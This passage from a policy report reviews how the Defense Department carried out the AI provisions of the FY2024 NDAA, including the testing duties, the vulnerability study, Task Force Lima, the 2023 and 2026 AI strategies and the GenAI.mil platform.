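The Secretary had to complete the process by April 20, 2024, extend it to the combatant commands, and inform the people who build AI systems and the troops who use them. It is unclear which framework the Officer selected for this purpose, if any, or whether the department has ever withdrawn a system under section 1544(b).

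Congress has since returned to the subject twice. In section 1531 of the NDAA for Fiscal Year 2025, it ordered an initiative to make AI systems easier for people to use and understand, with the Officer in a supporting role. Accuracy tests alone can miss problems with how easy a system is to use or understand. The parts tool, for example, might make good predictions but present them so confusingly that a supply officer orders the wrong gearbox.

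The second and larger effort is section 1533 of the NDAA for Fiscal Year 2026, which places an assessment team under the Officer and requires it to write a framework for the whole department. According to the Congressional Research Service, the framework covers how the department develops and buys AI, and includes performance standards for models, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the department's ethical principles. In 2023 Congress let the Officer choose a framework and said little about its contents. The newer law specifies more of what a good test includes, and it applies before the department buys a product, when rejecting a bad one is much cheaper.

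The summary of section 1533 includes no duty to stop using a system that fails, so that duty probably still comes from section 1544(b). The two sections would fit together well if the Officer adopted the new framework as the one section 1544(b) requires. Congress ordered another framework two years later, which suggests it was not satisfied with what the first order had produced, though it may simply have wanted one that suited newer models.

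### A study of how military AI can fail

Section 1545 required a study of weaknesses in the privacy, security and accuracy of AI-enabled military applications. The Senate wanted the CDAO to complete the study, according to Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill*. The enacted version makes the Secretary responsible and requires the Officer only to brief Congress on the interim findings.

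Congress required the study to assess whether the department's testing, training and auditing of individual foundational models were good enough to track them over time. The study also had to examine how multiple AI applications interact, and whether testers could detect "new, complex, and emergent behavior" among them. Two systems can each pass their tests and still behave badly together. For instance, the Navy's parts tool might order extra gearboxes, and a purchasing tool might register those orders as rising demand and buy still more. The parts tool might then treat the added purchases as evidence of a real shortage.

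The study also had to examine how the risks change as AI applications gain "increased agency", meaning they act with less human direction. This was a farsighted request in 2023, when most generative AI in use only answered prompts. The study had to cover whether systems that support military decisions would withstand an enemy's interference, and whether anyone could trace afterwards how they reached their outputs. Finally, the Secretary had to identify the test facilities, metrics and staff needed to keep making these assessments, and any research gaps that the department was not funding properly.

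The final report was due on December 22, 2024. It had to be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, but Congress did not require the department to publish it, and there is no known public version. This is a pity, because the subject has become more pressing and much of the report would presumably be useful outside the military.

### The deadlines, and what is known about them

At least one of the Officer's duties lies outside Title XV, where the Act's other AI provisions are. Section 346 (section 345 in the House bill) required the Officer to design a pilot program that uses AI to plan aerial refueling and manage fuel when an enemy is trying to disrupt supplies. The Officer had to work with the Air Force and the acquisition Under Secretary, and coordinate with the commands responsible for transport and for the Indo-Pacific. The pilot would compare AI-driven planning with the work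 of trained Air Force planners, look for savings in fuel and money, and check whether the new tools fit the department's logistics systems. Few other provisions in the Act specify a use for AI so exactly.

The table gives deadlines as calendar dates, counted from December 22, 2023. "Defense committees" means the congressional defense committees, and "none known" means only that no public evidence is known.

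| Due | Duty | Recipient | Public evidence of delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 21, 2024 | Plan for using the purchasing authority (section 1541) | Defense committees | None known |
| March 21, 2024 | Demonstration of a capability bought with it (section 1541) | Not named | None known, though the procurement office was open |
| March 21, 2024 | Design of the refueling pilot (section 346) | None | None known |
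| April 20, 2024 | Testing process, and guidance on the Officer's power over data (section 1544) | None | A CDAO memo on data access, probably not the required guidance |
| May 20, 2024 | Briefing on section 1544 | Defense committees | None known |
| June 19, 2024 | Bug bounty program developed (section 1542) | None | Related exercises, but no standing program |
| June 19, 2024 | Interim briefing on the vulnerability study (section 1545) | Defense committees | None known |
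| June 2024, then at least every 18 months | Governing Council report (section 1521) | Secretary and defense committees | None known |
| December 22, 2024 | Briefing on bug bounties (section 1542) | Defense committees | None known |
| December 22, 2024 | Final report of the vulnerability study (section 1545) | Defense committees | None known |
| December 22, 2024 | Start of the refueling pilot, and a report on it (section 346) | House and Senate Armed Services Committees | None known |
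| Twice a year | Briefings on foreign "key terrain" data (section 1523) | House and Senate defense and intelligence committees | None known |

The lack of a public record in the last column proves little, as with the Governing Council's reports, because these briefings and documents were meant for a few committees. The department may have met all of those deadlines or missed several. The Act sets no penalty for lateness.

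The gaps are more significant where a duty would be hard to carry out in private. A bug bounty needs outside participants, so the CDAO would have to advertise a standing program for deployed models. The testing process is similar, because the Secretary had to explain it to developers and users throughout the department, and guidance for so many people tends to become public unless it is classified. The refueling pilot program is a less clear case. The Air Force could have good reasons to keep the results secret, but a program of any size would probably appear in a budget document or a contract notice. The authority to run it ends on January 1, 2027, so if the CDAO has not started by now, it almost certainly never will.

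## How does the law fit with the 2023 Strategy and Task Force Lima?

The Defense Department was already working on many of these subjects, independently of the law, when Congress passed the 2024 Act. In August 2023, four months before President Biden signed it, Hicks set up Task Force Lima, a group led by the CDAO that studied generative AI until December 2024. In November 2023 she released a new strategy for data and AI.

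### Good data first, with components in charge

The Department of Defense's *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023) ("the 2023 Strategy") replaced the department's AI strategy of 2018 and its data strategy of 2020. It has six goals:

1. Improve the quality and availability of data.
2. Deliver useful tools for business and warfighting.
3. Strengthen governance and remove policy barriers.
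4. Invest in infrastructure that is interoperable but federated, meaning that different components run different parts of it.
5. Build partnerships with other agencies, industry, universities and allies.
6. Hire, train and keep people with digital skills.

The goals support an "AI Hierarchy of Needs", a pyramid with good data at the base. Analytics and metrics come next, showing leaders what is happening in their field. Responsible AI is at the top, meaning AI that the department designs, tests and uses under its ethical principles. In the helicopter parts example, the Navy would first get its ships to keep complete repair records, then build a simple dashboard of parts in short supply, and only then train a model to predict shortages.

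The strategy leaves most of the work to components. The people who produce data are supposed to manage it as a "product", with known users, quality standards and access controls, and the strategy rules out a central team to manage all the department's data. Hicks said at the release that the new strategy took account of industry's recent advances in decentralized data management, according to Nextgov's *DOD’s new AI and data strategy aims to scale adoption* (2023). The main exception is AI development platforms, some of which components should centralize because few people know how to build safe and reliable AI systems.

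Each component had 60 days to name an office responsible for carrying out the strategy. After that, it could tailor the work to its mission and to its own assessment of how mature its data was. This flexibility is reasonable in a department whose components differ so much, but it also lets a reluctant component name an office and then delay the work by rating its data as immature.

### Where the law has more force

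Congress did not organize the 2024 Act around the strategy's goals, but most of the goals have a rough counterpart in it.

| Goal of the 2023 Strategy | Closest provisions of the Act | What the Act adds |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | Sections 1521(a) and 1523 | A power for the Officer to access and control components' data |
| Useful tools | Sections 1541 and 346 | Authority to sign contracts, and an order to design a refueling pilot |
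| Governance | Sections 1521(b) and 1544(b) | A council set up by law, and a duty to stop using AI that fails its tests and cannot be fixed |
| Federated infrastructure | Section 1544(a)(9) and (10) | Deadlines for data repositories and for a plan to put language models on classified networks |
| Partnerships | Sections 1542 and 1544(a)(12) | A bug bounty, and a policy to protect companies' intellectual property |
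| Digital talent | Section 1544(a)(5) and (6) | Assessments of staffing and training, but no new hiring powers |

The Act adds most to the 2023 Strategy's goals on data and governance. A Deputy Secretary can replace a strategy at any time, but the Act's duties bind later Secretaries until those duties expire or Congress repeals them.

The law and the strategy can conflict over who controls data. If the Officer uses section 1521(a) only to obtain a copy of the Navy's repair records, the Navy still manages them and there is no conflict. But if the Officer tells the Navy how to store and correct the records, this takes over decisions that the strategy leaves to the Navy. The law would prevail in that case, but the power is optional, so an Officer who prefers the strategy's approach can follow it and use the power only on components that refuse to share.

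The law and the strategy also differ in a smaller way over councils. The strategy relies on an existing CDAO Council, whose members are mostly deputies and vice chiefs. That council includes the combatant commands and the National Guard Bureau, which have no seats of their own on the more senior Governing Council. It is unclear whether the department merged the two bodies.

Section 1544(a)(1) of the Act requires the Secretary to document procedures for periodically reviewing the 2018 AI strategy "or any successor strategy", along with the military departments' annexes. Hicks had replaced the 2018 strategy the month before the Act passed, so the duty applied to the 2023 Strategy from the start. The CDAO had already promised to review the strategy every year, which would have made this one of the easier duties to fulfill. It is unclear whether the Secretary ever documented the procedures.

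### Task Force Lima

In a memo of August 10, 2023, *Establishment of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Department of Defense, 2023), Hicks directed Task Force Lima to "develop, evaluate, recommend, and monitor" generative AI across the department. The CDAO's Algorithmic Warfare Directorate chaired the task force, in collaboration with the Chief Information Officer and the Under Secretaries for policy, research, acquisition and intelligence.

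Under the memo, the group was to speed up promising projects, connect scattered research efforts, and work out what generative AI would mean for areas such as doctrine, training and organization. It was also to teach people to use the technology responsibly and coordinate the department's dealings with outsiders. It could recommend policy but not make it. Its lessons went to a working council on responsible AI, and larger questions could go through the CDAO Council to the Deputy Secretary's management group.

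Task Force Lima started by collecting proposed uses for generative AI, and by February 2024 it had more than 180, according to Nextgov's *DOD’s generative AI task force looks for ‘blind spots’*. Its mission commander, Navy Captain Manuel Xavier Lugo, estimated that in about 60 percent of them "all [DOD personnel] are asking for is a chatbot". Many of the uses would automate routine work such as summarizing email, but Lugo pointed out that a summary could leave out a message ordering someone to a meeting with the boss.

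Martell told Congress in March 2024 that the CDAO was also developing a "maturity model" to help the department decide which language models suited which uses, and had asked industry for comments on it. Defense One's *The Pentagon's generative-AI task force* reported that by July the task force was sending its recommendations to Plumb, by then the Officer, who wanted limits within which components could experiment on their own. Letting components experiment within limits applied the strategy's federated approach to generative AI.

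Hicks had planned for the group to run for 18 months, but Plumb closed it after 16. The department published only a short version of the group's final report, the CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*. The group had found many promising operational and administrative uses, but units trying to expand their pilots were running into technical and policy problems. Models still invented facts, could not explain their outputs and had security flaws, and methods for testing them were limited. Procurement rules designed for hardware were too slow, and so was the process for authorizing software to run on military networks. Even the most advanced pilots lacked computing power.

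Few of these findings would have surprised people who followed AI in 2024, and the summary contains no measurements from the pilots. The recommendations are more specific. The group wanted the department to provisionally authorize language model services on the main commercial clouds, place testers inside pilot projects, and give users plain-language guidance on what the models could and could not do. It also recommended buying commercial products where possible and reserving research money for problems that industry would not solve. One such problem is "classification by aggregation", in which individually harmless facts become secret when a person or chatbot combines them.

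The CDAO proposed dividing the remaining work among the department's offices in eight tasks and listed itself as the lead office for all of them.

### What Congress wanted by April 2024

Section 1544(a), which ETO AGORA reproduces, gave the Secretary until April 20, 2024, to complete fourteen tasks. Task Force Lima's work overlaps with four of them.

Paragraph (4) required a strategic plan for developing, using and securing generative AI, including a policy on defending against an adversary's use of it. Task Force Lima was the obvious group to draft this plan, but it was still passing recommendations to Plumb three months after the deadline. In December 2024 the CDAO was still calling for an acquisition strategy and more work on policy. If the Secretary delivered a plan on time, it was a separate document from Lima's recommendations. Lima's executive summary does not cover defense against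 an adversary's generative AI.

Paragraph (8) required the department to have a plan to protect the integrity, availability and privacy of its AI models and the data behind them, for example from an intruder who alters training data. Lima's summary focuses more on leaks, such as an employee pasting sensitive material into a public chatbot. It proposed expanding the department's own experimental chatbots, NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, to give staff a safer alternative. That protects the department's information but does little to protect the models, though Lima also recommended further work on security standards.

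Paragraph (7) required a timeline and guidance for establishing a common lexicon of AI terms. The CDAO has published a lexicon, linked from its *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* page, but it covers only generative AI. Congress wanted a lexicon for all the department's AI-related activities, and wanted the secretaries of the military departments to help establish it.

The fourth overlap is with paragraph (10), a plan to identify commercial language models and make them available, "as appropriate", on classified networks. Lima recommended that the department make sure it could license the most advanced models and tell industry how much classified cloud computing it would need. In May 2026, two years after the deadline, the department announced that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, would deploy their AI on its classified networks (Department of War's *The War Department Announces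 Agreements with Leading AI Companies*).

Commercial models were already in use there. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael said the department had relied on a single supplier, Anthropic, and called this a mistake. Anthropic had insisted on contract terms restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department rejected the terms, and by September 2026 it had moved about 90 percent of the classified work to other vendors. The plan in paragraph (10) seems meant to cover several models, which would have made the dispute less disruptive. The department may have written such a plan and not followed it.

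Most of the other tasks, such as setting performance metrics for AI and preparing to defend the department against hostile AI, have little to do with Lima. In paragraph (14), Congress told the Secretary to clarify the guidance on human oversight when algorithms generate "offensive or lethal courses of action for tactical operations". It did not say how much oversight to require, so the Secretary could comply by issuing a clear rule that required very little.

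### From pilots to GenAI.mil

Plumb closed Task Force Lima and announced its successor, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, on the same day. She said Lima's recommendations were concrete enough to set up the new cell "for actual execution" (Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell*). The CDAO ran the cell with the Defense Innovation Unit, and the cell started with $100 million from the fiscal 2024 and 2025 budgets, AFCEA reported.

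The cell's pilots covered fifteen areas that Lima identified. Eight were in warfighting, such as operational planning, intelligence and cyber operations, and seven were in administration, such as health care information, legal analysis and procurement. The cell also paid for shared infrastructure and testing tools, which was sensible because Lima had found pilots that could not expand.

A year later the department launched its GenAI.mil platform. The Department of War's announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), credits the cell with driving the launch. Google's Gemini was the first model available, and the platform could handle sensitive but unclassified information. ChatGPT and Grok followed in August 2026. Lima had recommended both using commercial products and expanding the department's own chatbots, but the department put far more effort into using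 commercial products.

About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI in early 2025, according to James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering. By September 2026, when GenAI.mil was less than a year old, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it, and about half a million seemed to use it nearly every day, Mazol said in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* (Harper, 2026). The same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from another senior official. The two officials were probably counting different things.

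It is harder to tell how much the platform helps. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home could replace four hours of work on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil did not work inside the official's inbox. Lima had been studying email summaries, among other uses, two and a half years earlier. The official also complained of being unable to build agents, AI programs that carry out tasks with some independence, although the department says its staff have deployed hundreds of thousands of them. Access to the tools may vary, or the official may have meant more capable agents. Computing power is also still short. Stanley, the current Officer, said in September 2026 that the department did not have the capacity to put AI into everything.

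### The 2026 strategy puts speed first

The AI strategy that Hegseth issued on January 9, 2026 made GenAI.mil one of seven "Pace-Setting Projects" (Department of War, 2026). Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The unclassified memo contains no rule on human oversight of these agents, so the guidance Congress ordered in paragraph (14) has become more important.

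The new strategy accepts more risk than the 2023 Strategy. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and told the CDAO to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove. The 2023 Strategy also emphasized speed, but treated rigorous testing as part of responsible AI. In the new strategy, "Responsible AI" mostly means models without ideological "tuning" or vendor restrictions on lawful military use.

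Hegseth went further than Congress had on data. The CDAO may now direct the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security rules. If the Navy, for example, refused to release its repair records, it would have seven days to justify the refusal to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who would resolve the matter or take it to the Deputy Secretary. Section 1521(a) has no such deadline or procedure. Components still keep their own data and list it in federated catalogs, so the memo combines the 2023 Strategy's decentralized management with the central access that Congress wanted.

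Hegseth did not cite the 2024 Act for any of this. He relied on an executive order, the White House's AI Action Plan and Hicks's 2021 memo on data. The CDAO presented Lima's findings as a response to President Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI, and the department attributed GenAI.mil to the Action Plan and the classified-network agreements to its new AI strategy. Even Martell, who described Lima to Congress a month before the deadline in section 1544, did not mention the section in his written statement. Announcements often leave out the statutes behind a program, so these omissions do not prove that the Act had no influence. But the department had begun this kind of work before the Act passed, and there is no public evidence that it launched any of these efforts in order to comply with the Act.

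Hegseth's memo also did not withdraw the 2023 Strategy. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* cites both documents as sources of its authority, so any review under section 1544(a)(1) should probably cover both.

The difference between a strategy and a law matters more under the new approach because Hegseth ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with the power to waive "non-statutory requirements". The board could exempt a project from guidelines that grew out of Lima's work, or from most of the 2023 Strategy, but not from the duty in section 1544(b) to discontinue failed systems.
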